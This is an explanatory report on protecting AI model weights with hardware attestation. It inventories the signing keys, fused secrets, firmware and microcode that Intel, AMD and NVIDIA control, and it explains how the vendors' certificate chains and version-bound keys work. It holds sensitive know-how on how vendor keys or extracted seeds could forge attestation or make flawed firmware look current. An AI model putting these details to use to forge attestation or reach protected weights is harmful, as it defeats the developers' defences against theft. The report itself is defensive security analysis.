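# Relying on Chip Vendors' Firmware and Attestation Keys to Protect AI Model Weights

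## How attestation controls access to model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that a computer uses to calculate the model's response to each request. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI developer Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular). Weights are stored in ordinary files, so anyone who copies the files has the model, without paying for its training and without the filters and account checks that the developer puts around its own service.

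Developers use attestation to decide which machines may decrypt model weights. A developer keeps the weights encrypted and releases the key only to a machine whose processor proves, with a signed report, that the machine is running approved code isolated from its administrators. Done well, this prevents cloud administrators and many of the developer's own employees from reading the weights. But the proof depends on hardware, code and signing keys that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA control, and the developer doesn't vet or supervise the people at those companies who manage them.

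Model weights are harder to keep offline than most secrets. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) compares them with a certificate authority's root key and a cryptocurrency wallet, both of which can be kept on an offline machine. Weights are of little use offline, since customers reach them over the internet and researchers need them to train new models. Ordinary encryption protects the files on disk and in transit, but the processor has to compute on unencrypted weights. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted data, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, it was not mature enough for models of this size when they wrote. A running model's weights are therefore readable in memory, and on a conventional server anyone who controls the operating system can copy them.

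The incentive to steal model weights has grown. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes its Mythos model as capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. A security blog's digest of the company's risk disclosures, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that theft looks cheaper by comparison as developers tighten customer checks and make it harder to imitate a model by training on its answers. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the research organisation RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, the general term for this use of hardware, for any model that must withstand theft by state-sponsored groups or the most capable states.

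### Signatures, firmware and fuses

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that runs code and holds data out of reach of the machine's operator and other software. A confidential virtual machine is a virtual computer, with its own operating system, running inside such an environment. Intel sells the technology as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. The hypervisor, the host program that starts and schedules virtual machines, can normally read all of their memory. With a confidential virtual machine, it can read only ciphertext, because the chip encrypts the virtual machine's data before sending it to the memory modules.

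The chip's evidence about such a machine is an attestation report, which is useful because it is digitally signed. To sign a message, the holder of a private key uses it to compute a short value from the message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that this private key produced the value for exactly that message. The check identifies the key that signed the message, but not who held the key at the time.

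Certificates link the key in a chip to an identity that outsiders can recognise. Each certificate is a signed statement of who or what owns a public key. The certificates form a chain in which the vendor's root key signs the certificate for an intermediate key, the intermediate key signs the certificate for a single chip's device key, and the device key signs attestation reports. A customer with a copy of the vendor's public root key can check every link.

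Firmware, vendor-written software that runs below the operating system, does the measuring and signing. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's server chips run it on a small separate processor in the same piece of silicon, which starts before the main cores and creates the memory encryption keys. Microcode is vendor-written code inside the main cores that defines how some instructions behave. Vendors update both firmware and microcode after sale, and a chip accepts an update only if it is signed with the vendor's firmware signing key. Fuses are memory that the factory can write only once. They hold the chip's permanent secrets, from which AMD's device keys are derived.

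Old firmware often has known security flaws, so each version carries a security version number, which the vendor raises when it fixes a flaw. The attestation report includes this number, so a customer can reject chips whose number is too low.

### One key release, from storage to memory

Suppose a developer wants to serve a model from a rented server with AMD processors. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts that key with a second key that stays inside the key release service. The encrypted files can go into ordinary cloud storage, but they are still worth guarding because a thief can keep a copy for years and wait for a way to decrypt it.

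The cloud host starts a confidential virtual machine from an image that the developer has supplied. The image contains a loader, a program that fetches, decrypts and runs a model. It contains no secrets, because anyone with the image could extract them. While the host loads the image, AMD's firmware computes a fingerprint of it with a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short value that nobody can feasibly reproduce from different data. For each ordinary page of memory, the firmware calculates:

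dᵢ = SHA-384(dᵢ₋₁, SHA-384(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ)

Here d is the running fingerprint and SHA-384 is the hash function. Each step includes the previous result, so changing one byte or reordering the pages changes the final value, which is called the measurement. In a typical launch, the measurement covers the virtual machine's boot firmware, kernel, initial files and start-up settings. It doesn't cover anything the machine loads later, so the loader itself has to check whatever it fetches.

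Once running, the loader creates a fresh key pair and requests a report from the chip's firmware. It can include 64 bytes of its own data, such as a hash computed over both the new public key and a random number from the verifier, the service that will check the report. The firmware combines those bytes with the measurement and the version numbers in a report of about a kilobyte, which it signs with the device key. The random number lets the verifier reject old reports. The hash ties the report to a private key that exists only inside this virtual machine, so a copied report is useless to anyone else.

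The verifier follows the certificates up to AMD's root, consults AMD's list of revoked certificates and checks the report's signature. A report can pass these checks and still describe a genuine AMD chip running an attacker's program. The verifier therefore compares the report's contents with what the developer expects: the measurement, a minimum firmware version, a flag showing that debugging is off, and the 64 bytes. To know the right measurement in advance, the developer has to be able to rebuild the image byte for byte. Asad and colleagues point out that a single timestamp inside a program file is enough to change the measurement.

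Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which must also supply evidence. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a process in which the virtual machine gathers reports from the CPU and GPU, and the verifier can delegate checking them to services run by the vendors, NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service or Intel Trust Authority. A developer that delegates the checking relies on chip vendors for both the evidence and its verification.

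If the verifier accepts, the key release service decrypts the data key, re-encrypts it under the loader's fresh public key and sends it back. The host relays the message but cannot read it. The loader decrypts the weights in protected memory and, in one common design, re-encrypts them for the GPU, which decrypts them in its own protected memory.

Attestation provides little information about what happens after launch. The measurement describes the machine at launch, and it stays the same if somebody exploits a bug in the loader an hour later. Refusing a later request also does not take back a key that the service has already sent.

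### Who can still reach the weights

The table shows who can access a served model's weights with and without this arrangement. The information on hardware comes from Asad and colleagues, and the information on the people who handle the keys comes from Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

| Party | Ordinary server | Attested key release |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud administrators and host software | Can read weights in memory | See ciphertext, though they can still stop the machine |
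| Other customers on the same host | Can read weights after breaking into the hypervisor | See ciphertext even then |
| Developer's staff with access to storage or servers | Can copy the weights | Can copy only encrypted files |
| People with physical access to the running machine | Can read weights | Can try attacks that need special equipment |
| Authors and builders of the loader | Can read weights | Can still take them by altering the code before approval |
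| Administrators of the key release policy | No such role | Can approve a machine of their own |
| Chip vendor's engineers and key custodians | Could plant a flaw in the chip | Could also sign malicious firmware or false reports |

The administrators who set the access policy can also expose the weights, though they are easy to overlook. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account at a cloud provider. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage and the key that protects them, edits the access policy, and decrypts the weights without attacking any chip. The people who write the loader have similar power because their program handles decrypted weights by design, and an intruder on the machine that builds the loader can insert code without their involvement.

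The row for the developer's staff is also conditional, since it applies only to copies of the weights protected by attestation. Training normally takes place outside a trusted execution environment, which leaves readable weights on research systems and perhaps in backups. To shut out its own staff, a developer has to destroy those copies or move training inside a trusted execution environment too.

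Asad and colleagues, who write for the company Confidential.ai, are unusually explicit about what a customer must trust. AMD must have built no backdoor into the silicon and must keep its root keys safe. The firmware on its security processor must have no exploitable flaws, and its certificate service must issue authentic certificates. The customer also trusts the microcode, the cryptographic algorithms, the code in the virtual machine and whoever houses the running hardware. The cloud company that owns the building usually runs the hypervisor too, so the customer must trust that company not to tamper with the hardware, even though the design treats all of its software as untrusted.

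They say the result "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one". They count this as an improvement because the assumptions are public and bounded, and because a failure at AMD would be one well-defined event, whereas a conventional deployment has many people who might misbehave. This is a fair point, since a short list of dependencies is easier to watch, but a failure at the vendor would also reach further. A bribed administrator exposes the machines that person can reach, while a stolen vendor root key casts doubt on reports from every chip that depends on it.

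The mathematics in attestation covers only the signature. Whether the firmware measured correctly, and whether anyone outside the chip also has the key, depends on the vendor's engineering and staff. Vendors describe the technology more generously. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* presents it as minimising who must be trusted, and in describing key release, NVIDIA says the hardware "mathematically" proves that the environment is secure.

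### What developers have said about their own use

There is little public evidence that frontier developers protect their own weights this way. In 2024, OpenAI said it wanted weights to stay encrypted until they reach an attested GPU, and only the GPUs of authorised parties to be able to decrypt them. It called the technology "still nascent" and did not expect it to be flawless. An undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Hardware Platform Security Architect*, describes a team that works on hardware enclaves and confidential computing on GPUs, and lists Intel and AMD technology among the systems the recruit would deploy. OpenAI therefore employs people to do this work, but that doesn't show that its production weights depend on it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, but private inference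 uses the hardware to protect customers' prompts.

Anthropic has published more about its controls but does not list attested hardware among them. Its February 2026 Risk Report lists ten notable measures for weight security, such as limits on outgoing bandwidth and approval by a second employee, and the digest of the August edition lists the same ten. In October, Anthropic added goals for datacenter physical security and platform security to its Frontier Safety Roadmap and said it planned to run inference in isolated environments soon. The public text does not mention confidential computing. Anthropic redacts parts of these documents, so the omission is only weak evidence that it does not use attested hardware.

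Google comes closest to saying that it protects model weights this way. It offers its Gemini models on servers in customers' own data centres, and Google Cloud promotes NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing for that purpose. IT-Online reported that the technology secures the models against unauthorised access, which matters because Google does not control those data centres. In April 2026 NVIDIA said that a preview service on Google's public cloud helps to protect AI models, among other things. These claims come from product announcements, and no outside audit supports them.

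Elsewhere, companies mostly use the same hardware for purposes other than protecting weights, or have only demonstrated how it could protect them. The developer Cohere sells a confidential service designed, according to its *Security Model*, to hide customers' prompts and answers from everyone involved in running it, including Cohere. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, has proposed an open standard for tying weights to approved hardware, but *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

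### The staff a developer cannot vet

Background checks, access reviews and two-person rules work because an employer can impose them. Anthropic can require a second employee to approve a colleague's request for weights. It can make privileged accounts log in again every hour and, as it reported in August, cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access. It cannot impose these controls on AMD's firmware engineers or on the people who guard the root keys at Intel and NVIDIA. Those companies no doubt have their own rules, but an AI developer does not write them or see the access logs.

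The gap matters because protection against insiders is what makes attested hardware attractive. Anthropic's February report excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the scope of its protections, defining them as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Attested key release would deny many of these insiders access to the weights, but it would also give insiders at three other companies a way to reach them that Anthropic's rules for its own employees don't cover. A two-person rule, which stops an employee from obtaining the weights alone, would not apply, because a key release service releases the key automatically when it receives a valid report, without approval from anyone at the developer.

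## List the keys and code that Intel and AMD control

A developer that can't vet a vendor's staff can still list what those staff control. For each key, the list should record where it was made, who has a copy, what it signs and whether anyone can replace it. For each piece of code, it should record what the code handles and whether outsiders can inspect it. Intel and AMD both place a secret in every processor at the factory, from which the processor derives its signing keys. Intel's older documents describe keeping a copy of the secret, but AMD does not appear to have explained what it keeps.

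### Intel's two secrets in the fuses

Intel designed its attestation keys for SGX, an older technology that isolates part of a program, called an enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine. TDX relies on the same keys. Intel's overview of its attestation services lists one certificate service for both technologies. An Intel enclave also signs the quote (Intel's name for an attestation report) that a TDX virtual machine presents, so developers who use TDX depend on SGX even if they never write an enclave.

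Each processor has two random secrets in its fuses. It uses one, the root provisioning key, to derive the keys that prove it is a genuine Intel chip. It uses the other, the root sealing key, to derive the keys that enclaves use to encrypt data before saving it to disk.

Intel keeps a copy of every processor's root provisioning key, according to Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, the documentation for a confidential computing product. Intel needs the copy to work out which public key a particular chip will derive, so that it can certify that key. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, an article about a researcher who read the key out of a discontinued budget processor, gives more detail from older Intel documents. Intel generated a separate key for each processor, wrote it into the fuses and stored the copy in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that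 uses keys without revealing them. Intel no longer publishes documentation on this key, so a developer cannot confirm that it still handles the key this way.

The Intel Key Generation Facility, which produces these keys, is part of DCP LLC, a wholly owned Intel subsidiary. *Platform Security Services Overview*, a white paper written for Intel by Cabre, Chaudhari and Chowdhury, describes a plan for the facility to generate keys and sign certificates for other hardware makers too. According to the paper, Intel runs dozens of certificate authorities for its own products and has done this kind of work for over 20 years. That is evidence of experience, but a developer can't learn from it who can enter the facility or how many people it takes to use a key.

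Intel says it treats the root sealing key differently. In a support article last reviewed in July 2024, the company says it generates the key at random, burns it into the fuses and then removes all traces of it from its own systems. An Intel support agent gave the same answer on the company's forum when a user asked how a chipmaker could avoid knowing a key that it put in the chip.

Outsiders can't test this answer. A processor behaves the same whether or not somebody kept a copy of its key, and its owner can't read the key from the fuses to compare it with anything. An auditor could inspect the factory's equipment and logs to check whether the process deletes keys as designed, but even a thorough audit couldn't rule out a copy made outside that process. Intel's support article cites no audit.

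A hidden copy of the sealing key would matter mainly to customers who keep sealed data on disk, but it could also affect attestation. In Intel's original SGX design, a provisioning enclave obtained the key for signing quotes and encrypted it under a sealing key. The quoting enclave later decrypted the signing key for use. A copy of the root sealing key could have helped a thief who had the encrypted signing key to decrypt it.

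### How an Intel processor signs a quote

The root provisioning key is used to derive other keys, not to sign. Sharemind explains that software can use it only through a processor instruction, which combines it with the identity of whoever signed the requesting enclave and returns a derived key. An enclave signed by Intel can obtain the provisioning certification key (PCK), which is the device key in Intel's system, while an enclave signed by anyone else gets a different key that Intel has never certified. According to Intel's glossary, only enclaves signed by Intel can access the PCK. The Fedora Project, whose Linux distribution packages some of these enclaves, describes the derived key as known only to the enclave and Intel.

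Whoever holds Intel's enclave signing key can write an enclave that obtains the PCK on any Intel server where the enclave runs. Intel also can't change the signing key quietly, because each processor's PCK depends on the signer's identity. A new signing key would give every processor a new PCK, and each new PCK would need a new certificate.

Three pieces of Intel software help produce a quote for a TDX machine. The TDX module runs between the hypervisor and the virtual machine, and measures the machine as the host builds it. When the machine requests a report, the processor produces one that only software on the same chip can check. The quoting enclave checks this report and signs it with an attestation key it generated itself. The provisioning certification enclave uses the PCK to sign a statement that identifies the quoting enclave and its public attestation key. Intel's certificate for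 the PCK connects that statement to Intel's root.

Intel (2020) specifies these certificates. The root certificate is valid until the end of 2049. The root certifies two intermediate authorities, one for single-processor servers and one for multi-processor servers, whose certificates last about 15 years. A PCK certificate lasts about seven years. Intel publishes a revocation list for the root and one for each intermediate authority.

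The root also certifies a key that signs Intel's data about firmware security. Verifiers use this data to decide whether a chip's firmware is up to date, so someone with the key could make old, flawed firmware look current. The key is easy to leave out of an inventory because it never signs a quote.

Each PCK certificate applies to one chip or server at one set of security version numbers, with sixteen numbers for the platform's components and one for the certification enclave. When Intel raises one of those numbers, the chip derives a new PCK and needs a new certificate. This makes the PCK replaceable, unlike the fused secret it is derived from.

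Verifiers get the certificates from Intel's online Provisioning Certification Service. A data centre can cache them locally, so verifiers don't have to contact Intel for every quote and key releases can continue during an Intel outage. However, a developer that relies on the cache has to refresh it to learn of revocations.

### What Intel receives from servers with several processors

Servers that hold GPUs usually have two processors. According to Intel's guide to attestation on such servers, the PCK comes from random platform keys that all the processors share, instead of from one chip's fuses. Microcode generates these keys when the assembled machine first starts. Each processor encrypts them under a hardware key derived from its own fuses, and the server's start-up firmware, the BIOS, stores the encrypted copies for the next boot.

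The server has to register with Intel because its platform keys did not exist when the chips left the factory. Microcode assembles a file called a platform manifest, which contains the platform keys and a signature from every processor. The keys are encrypted for Intel's registration service. The service checks the signatures against a database of Intel's processor certificates. If every processor is in good standing, the service computes the PCK's public key and issues the certificate. A server that fails this check can still run protected software, but it cannot prove this to anyone else.

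Intel says the registration service computes the public half of the PCK. In this type of cryptography, the public key is calculated from the private key, so the service must also be able to compute the private half. Intel could use that private key to sign statements that a verifier could not distinguish from the server's own.

How long Intel keeps that ability depends on whether the server is registered directly or indirectly. In direct registration, the server's owner sends the manifest to the registration service and implicitly permits Intel to store the encrypted platform keys. In indirect registration, the owner keeps the manifest and submits it whenever it needs certificates. According to Intel's interface documentation, the service then discards the platform keys as soon as it derives the PCK, and retains only metadata about the platform. As with the root sealing key, customers have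 to trust Intel to delete the keys.

Intel calls this choice the keys caching policy. The owner sets it in the BIOS, according to Intel's configuration guide, and can't reverse it for an existing set of platform keys. On a rented server, the owner is the cloud company, which may never have asked its customers what they prefer. A developer can check the company's choice in the PCK certificate, where the Cached Keys field is true if Intel stores the keys.

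An owner who wants to change this choice later can reset the server and register it again. The reset erases the platform keys and makes microcode generate new ones, so platform keys are much easier to replace than a secret in the fuses.

Some customers have worried that registration also gives Intel their sealing keys. Anandakumar raised this on Intel's forum, reasoning that both kinds of key would come from a shared platform key. An Intel employee replied that the server generates separate provisioning and sealing roots, and sends only the provisioning root to Intel. The guide instead says that sealing keys are derived from the platform key and another value unique to the machine, so the platform key alone can't unlock sealed data. The two explanations don't quite match, but under either one Intel lacks something it would need to read that data.

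The registration service also has a signing key that authorises new processors to join an existing server, for example after a repair. When microcode receives such an authorisation, it checks a signature from the new processor and then gives that processor the server's platform keys. The Dynamic Platform field in the PCK certificate shows whether a server can accept new processors this way.

According to Intel's guide, each processor in these servers signs manifests with a registration key, which it derives from its fuses and the microcode's security version number. Whenever Intel releases microcode with a higher number, it issues a new certificate for every such processor, including those already in customers' data centres. To do that, Intel must either have kept a secret that lets it derive the new keys or have computed public keys for future versions before selling the chips. The guide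 doesn't specify which.

In principle, a server can use a registration authority other than Intel's, because the BIOS setting for it can be changed. Intel would still sign the enclaves and supply the processor certificates that authority must check.

### AMD's certificates and its two kinds of signing key

AMD's arrangement has fewer steps because the Secure Processor, a small separate processor on AMD's chips, signs reports itself, without an enclave. It normally signs with the versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK), which is unique to one chip running one set of firmware versions.

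AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) shows that each product, such as the Milan generation of server chips, has its own root key and root certificate. The root key certifies an intermediate key for the product family, which certifies the VCEKs of individual chips. Separate roots should limit the damage from one stolen key, since Milan's root key cannot certify keys for a later generation. They help much less if the same people and equipment guard all of them, which AMD's certificate documents don't cover.

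AMD distributes the certificates through its Key Distribution Service (KDS). A wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, describes the KDS as a single global service that supplies the whole chain, from the chip's certificate to AMD's root. A verifier requests a VCEK certificate by sending the KDS the chip's identifier and firmware versions, and the chip takes no part in this exchange.

Cloud providers can use a different signing key, the versioned loaded endorsement key (VLEK), which belongs to the provider rather than to a single chip. A provider identifies itself to the KDS and requests certificates and "hash sticks", the chains of secret values from which a chip derives VLEKs for different firmware versions. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), these secret values then reach the chip through an encrypted channel that depends on the VCEK.

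Since AMD's service supplies the hash sticks, AMD must be able to produce the secrets in them. A developer whose provider uses VLEKs can be sure that AMD has, or can regenerate, the key that signs its reports. With VCEKs, the developer has to infer this from how the key is derived.

### How AMD ties a key to a firmware version

In AMD's earlier designs, a chip had one permanent endorsement key. An attacker could load old, flawed firmware, steal the key and sign reports with any firmware version. Updating the firmware didn't help, because the key stayed the same. AMD introduced the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) so that old firmware could no longer obtain the key for newer firmware.

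Shen and Qin describe how this works on Milan. The chip's fuses hold a root seed, which counts as the seed for version 255. The seed for each lower version is the hash of the seed above it:

s₂₅₅ = root seed

sᵥ₋₁ = H(sᵥ)

Here sᵥ is the seed for version v and H is a hash function. The seed for version 10 is therefore the root seed after 245 rounds of hashing. Someone who steals seed 10 can hash it once to get seed 9, and keep hashing to get every seed down to version 0. To get seed 11, the thief would have to find an input whose hash is seed 10, which nobody can feasibly do. The holder of the root seed can compute every version's seed, including those for firmware that AMD has not yet written. Shen and Qin extracted this root seed from Milan chips.

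To support attestation after a rollback, AMD deliberately lets a chip with new firmware produce the keys for older firmware versions.

A real chip has more than one version number, so it repeats the process. Milan's trusted code has four layers. The boot ROM is permanent code in the silicon. The bootloader, the SEV firmware (which manages confidential virtual machines) and the processor's microcode are all updatable, and each has a version number from 0 to 255. Suppose that these three are at versions 3, 10 and 200:

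1. The boot ROM hashes the root seed 252 times to reach version 3 for the bootloader. It adds a block of zeros to the front of the result and hashes once more. The bootloader receives this value, and the boot ROM locks the root seed.
2. The value becomes the top of a new chain, at version 255. Another 245 hashes lead to version 10 for the SEV firmware, followed by another hash with zeros.
3. That result starts the last chain. It takes 55 hashes to reach version 200 for the microcode, and a final hash with zeros gives the seed for the VCEK.

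The zeros keep the chains separate. Without them, the extra hash would simply produce the seed for the version below.

The chain for the SEV firmware starts from a value that the bootloader receives, so a compromised bootloader can derive keys for every version of the SEV firmware, including future ones. AMD can stop this only by raising the bootloader's own version number; updating the SEV firmware alone would not be enough.

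The VCEK calculation includes the firmware's version numbers but not its code. If somebody with AMD's firmware signing key signed a malicious build and gave it the current version number, the chip would derive the same VCEK as it does for the genuine build.

### What AMD must keep to certify its chips

A verifier can request a certificate from the KDS for a particular chip and set of versions without involving the chip. To answer, AMD needs the matching public key, which nobody can calculate from public information. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) covers what the certificates contain and how to request them. AMD's published material on the VCEK does not appear to disclose what AMD stores to make the certificates.

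AMD could keep each chip's root seed, or another secret derived from it, and compute keys as requests arrive. Or it could compute the public keys at the factory and then discard the seed. The second approach would be safer, but AMD might have to store a key for every combination of version numbers. Three version numbers with 256 values each allow 16,777,216 combinations per chip, which at roughly 100 bytes per public key is about 1.7 gigabytes for every processor sold. AMD could store far fewer keys if it decided in advance which combinations it might release, but it can't know how many security flaws it will have to fix.

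AMD more likely keeps secrets from which it can derive its customers' VCEKs. This is an inference from the design, and AMD may have found another solution, particularly since it changed the version structure for its Turin generation. A developer should still assume that AMD keeps these secrets until it explains otherwise. It is worth asking AMD directly, because if it does keep them, a breach of its servers could expose chips' signing keys without anyone touching the chips.

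Shen and Qin report that AMD has also published nothing about how the chip protects its own copy of the root seed.

### Which code outsiders can inspect

The vendors' code matters as much as their keys because it determines what gets signed with them. Asad and colleagues point out that the hypervisor can't read the internal state of AMD's Secure Processor, even with full control of the main cores. This protects the customer from the cloud provider, but it also means that no independent component on the machine can check what the firmware does.

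Intel has opened more of its code. Its software for producing and checking quotes is open source, and Sharemind notes that a customer can audit the quoting enclave's source code instead of relying on Intel's reference values. Intel also publishes the source of the TDX module, with instructions for rebuilding it. Each TDX quote contains a hash of the running module, so a developer can compare that hash with one from its own build. This comparison would reveal a secretly altered module even if Intel had signed it, because the hashes would differ.

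However, the check depends on closed code. Microcode implements the instruction that derives the PCK. On servers with several processors, it also generates the platform keys and controls whether a new processor receives them. Intel distributes microcode in encrypted form, and a quote identifies it by version number, not by a hash that an outsider could reproduce. Even a developer who has read all of the TDX module's code still relies on microcode to report the module's hash correctly.

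AMD has published source code for the SEV firmware of its fourth-generation EPYC server chips. It has not published the source for the boot ROM, the bootloader, the microcode, or the modules that the bootloader runs to initialise the hardware before it loads the SEV firmware. An AMD attestation report lists firmware versions but contains no hash of the firmware, so a verifier cannot use it to confirm that a particular machine is running the published code.

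On Milan, some of the firmware is also encrypted in the motherboard's flash memory. The boot ROM contains a key that decrypts a second key, which decrypts a separate key for each firmware module. Shen and Qin found that most entries in AMD's security bulletins lacked the technical detail needed to understand a flaw, and they had to reverse-engineer the firmware to find the cause of one that AMD had disclosed in 2021. Closed code slows attackers down, but it did not stop Shen and Qin, and ordinary customers still have no practical way to review what the Secure Processor runs.

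### The inventory for both vendors

The table leaves out the virtual machine's own software and the GPU. "Intel" and "AMD" include subsidiaries and anyone else the company has given access.

| Key or code | Where it comes from and who has it | What it does | Can anyone replace or inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intel** | | | |
| Root certificate key | Held by Intel | Certifies the intermediate keys and the key for firmware security data | Verifiers would all have to accept a new root |
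| Intermediate keys | Held by Intel | Certify PCKs | Intel can certify new ones |
| Key for firmware security data | Held by Intel | Signs the data that verifiers use to judge firmware versions | Intel can certify a new one |
| Root provisioning key | Made by Intel, stored in fuses; Intel keeps a copy, according to older documents | Source of the PCK on single-processor servers | Not replaceable |
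| Root sealing key | Made at the factory, stored in fuses; Intel says it erases its copy | Source of the keys for enclaves' stored data | Not replaceable |
| Platform keys | Made by microcode; Intel stores them after direct registration and says it discards them after indirect registration | Source of the PCK on servers with several processors | The server's owner can reset them |
| Registration service keys | Held by Intel | Decrypt platform keys; authorise added processors | A server that changes registration authority needs new platform keys |
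| PCK | Derived on the server; Intel can derive it while it has the source key | Certifies the attestation key | Changes with security updates |
| Attestation key | Made by the quoting enclave | Signs quotes | The enclave can make a new one |
| Code signing keys | Held by Intel | Make chips accept microcode, the TDX module and Intel's enclaves | Hard to replace on chips already sold |
| TDX module and quoting enclave | Written and signed by Intel | Measure virtual machines; sign quotes | Source published |
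| Microcode | Written and signed by Intel | Derives keys and carries out security instructions | Updatable, but closed |
| **AMD** | | | |
| Root certificate keys | One per product, held by AMD | Certify the intermediate keys | Verifiers would all have to accept a new root |
| Intermediate keys | Separate keys for VCEKs and VLEKs in each product, held by AMD | Certify the keys that sign reports | AMD can certify new ones |
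| Root seed | Stored in fuses; AMD probably has it or an equivalent | Source of every VCEK for that chip | Not replaceable |
| VCEK | Derived on the chip; AMD can probably derive it too | Signs reports | Changes with firmware versions |
| VLEK | Derived from secrets that AMD supplies to the cloud provider | Signs reports in place of the VCEK | AMD can issue new secrets |
| Firmware signing keys | Held by AMD | Make chips accept firmware and microcode | Hard to replace on chips already sold |
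| Boot ROM | Built into the chip by AMD | Guards the root seed and checks the bootloader | Neither |
| Bootloader and microcode | Written and signed by AMD | Load the other firmware; run the main cores' instructions | Updatable, but closed |
| SEV firmware | Written and signed by AMD | Manages memory keys, measures virtual machines and produces reports | Updatable; source published for fourth-generation EPYC |

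## List the keys and code that NVIDIA controls

The CPU handles decrypted weights only while the loader passes them to the GPU. The weights then stay in plaintext in the GPU's memory for as long as the model runs. The inventory therefore needs an entry for NVIDIA, unless the developer uses chips from Google, Amazon or another maker, which have their own keys.

That entry is harder to fill in because NVIDIA publishes overviews for customers but few specifications. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed outside account. The researchers, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, pieced it together from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU.

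### The order in which the GPU starts

Besides its arithmetic cores, a GPU contains several small processors that manage and protect it. According to an answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, which Gu and colleagues attribute to an NVIDIA engineer, the startup order on the H100 is an external root-of-trust chip if the board has one, then the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP), and a security processor called SEC2.

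The external chip is the CEC1736, made by Microchip. It controls the flash memory that stores the GPU's firmware, approves updates to it, and can produce its own report on the flash's contents. It starts first and checks the FSP's firmware. The FSP's boot ROM then checks the same firmware, so an attacker who controlled Microchip's chip would still need NVIDIA's signature to load a malicious version.

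NVIDIA controls the identity of these external chips. According to NVIDIA's documentation for networking devices, their certificates all descend from an NVIDIA root, and NVIDIA doesn't support certificates from anyone else. This doesn't establish who signs the firmware on Microchip's chip. A developer should ask, because Microchip is another hardware company whose staff the developer can't vet.

The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the next stage, in which the GPU driver sends the FSP the location of a first piece of GSP firmware, along with its hash, a signature and a public key. If the signature is valid, the FSP starts that firmware, which then checks and loads the GSP's main program. The public key arrives in the same message as the signature, so the FSP must have some other way to recognise it as NVIDIA's, such as a stored hash,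 but the documentation doesn't explain how.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The GSP's firmware usually comes with the driver, so a routine driver update can also change the code that manages the GPU.

SEC2's place in the boot order is less certain. According to the forum answer, the GSP starts SEC2, while the kernel documentation says SEC2 plays no part in this boot process on Hopper or the newer Blackwell generation. Both can be right if SEC2 starts after the GSP. But Gu and colleagues found signs in NVIDIA's driver that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell. When a user asked what SEC2 does, the reply in *About CE and SEC2* was that this was an internal name and "we do not document these further".

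### The device key and its certificates

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each GPU's fuses. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says the GPU never exposes this private key to software, firmware or the host. This claim describes the finished chip and doesn't establish whether the key ever existed outside it or whether anyone kept a copy.

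NVIDIA has less reason than Intel or AMD to keep a copy of each chip's fused secret. Intel and AMD have to certify a new key whenever a security update changes a CPU's signing key, but an NVIDIA GPU certifies its own attestation key. When the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of certain firmware to derive the attestation key, which signs its reports. It then uses its device identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. NVIDIA only has to certify the device identity key, and it needs only the public half to do that.

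The device identity key never changes, so someone who extracted it could certify their own attestation key and sign reports describing any firmware, including versions NVIDIA had not yet released. AMD replaced its permanent endorsement key to solve a similar problem. NVIDIA can revoke the affected GPU's certificate, but only if it learns of the theft.

Since the attestation key depends on measurements of the firmware, a malicious build with the same version number as the genuine one may produce a different key. AMD's key would not change in that case. But the different key wouldn't expose the malicious build by itself, because the device identity key certifies whatever attestation key the GPU derives, so the verifier would have to notice the change in the report's measurements.

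NVIDIA's public material is inconsistent about which processor signs the report. Its patents assign the job to SEC2, one of its conference talks assigns attestation to the FSP, and the forum answer assigns it to part of the GSP's firmware. Gu and colleagues say the choice between the FSP and SEC2 makes no difference to security, since both are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a developer deciding whether to trust NVIDIA at all, but which processor signs matters more when NVIDIA announces a flaw in one processor's firmware and the developer has to decide whether the signing key is at risk.

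The full chain has five certificates:

1. The attestation certificate covers the key that signs reports.
2. The device identity certificate covers the key in the fuses.
3. The provisioner certificate covers the NVIDIA authority that certifies individual GPUs.
4. The model certificate sits above the provisioner certificate.
5. The root certificate is NVIDIA's own and signs itself.

The GPU supplies the first two certificates in the chain, and the driver supplies the rest. The verifier discards the driver's copy of the root certificate and uses a local copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise present a chain that ends in an attacker's root.

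### What the verifier checks

After checking the signatures in the chain, the verifier queries NVIDIA's online revocation service to check whether the certificates are still valid. It then requests the GPU's report and uses the attestation certificate to check the report's signature.

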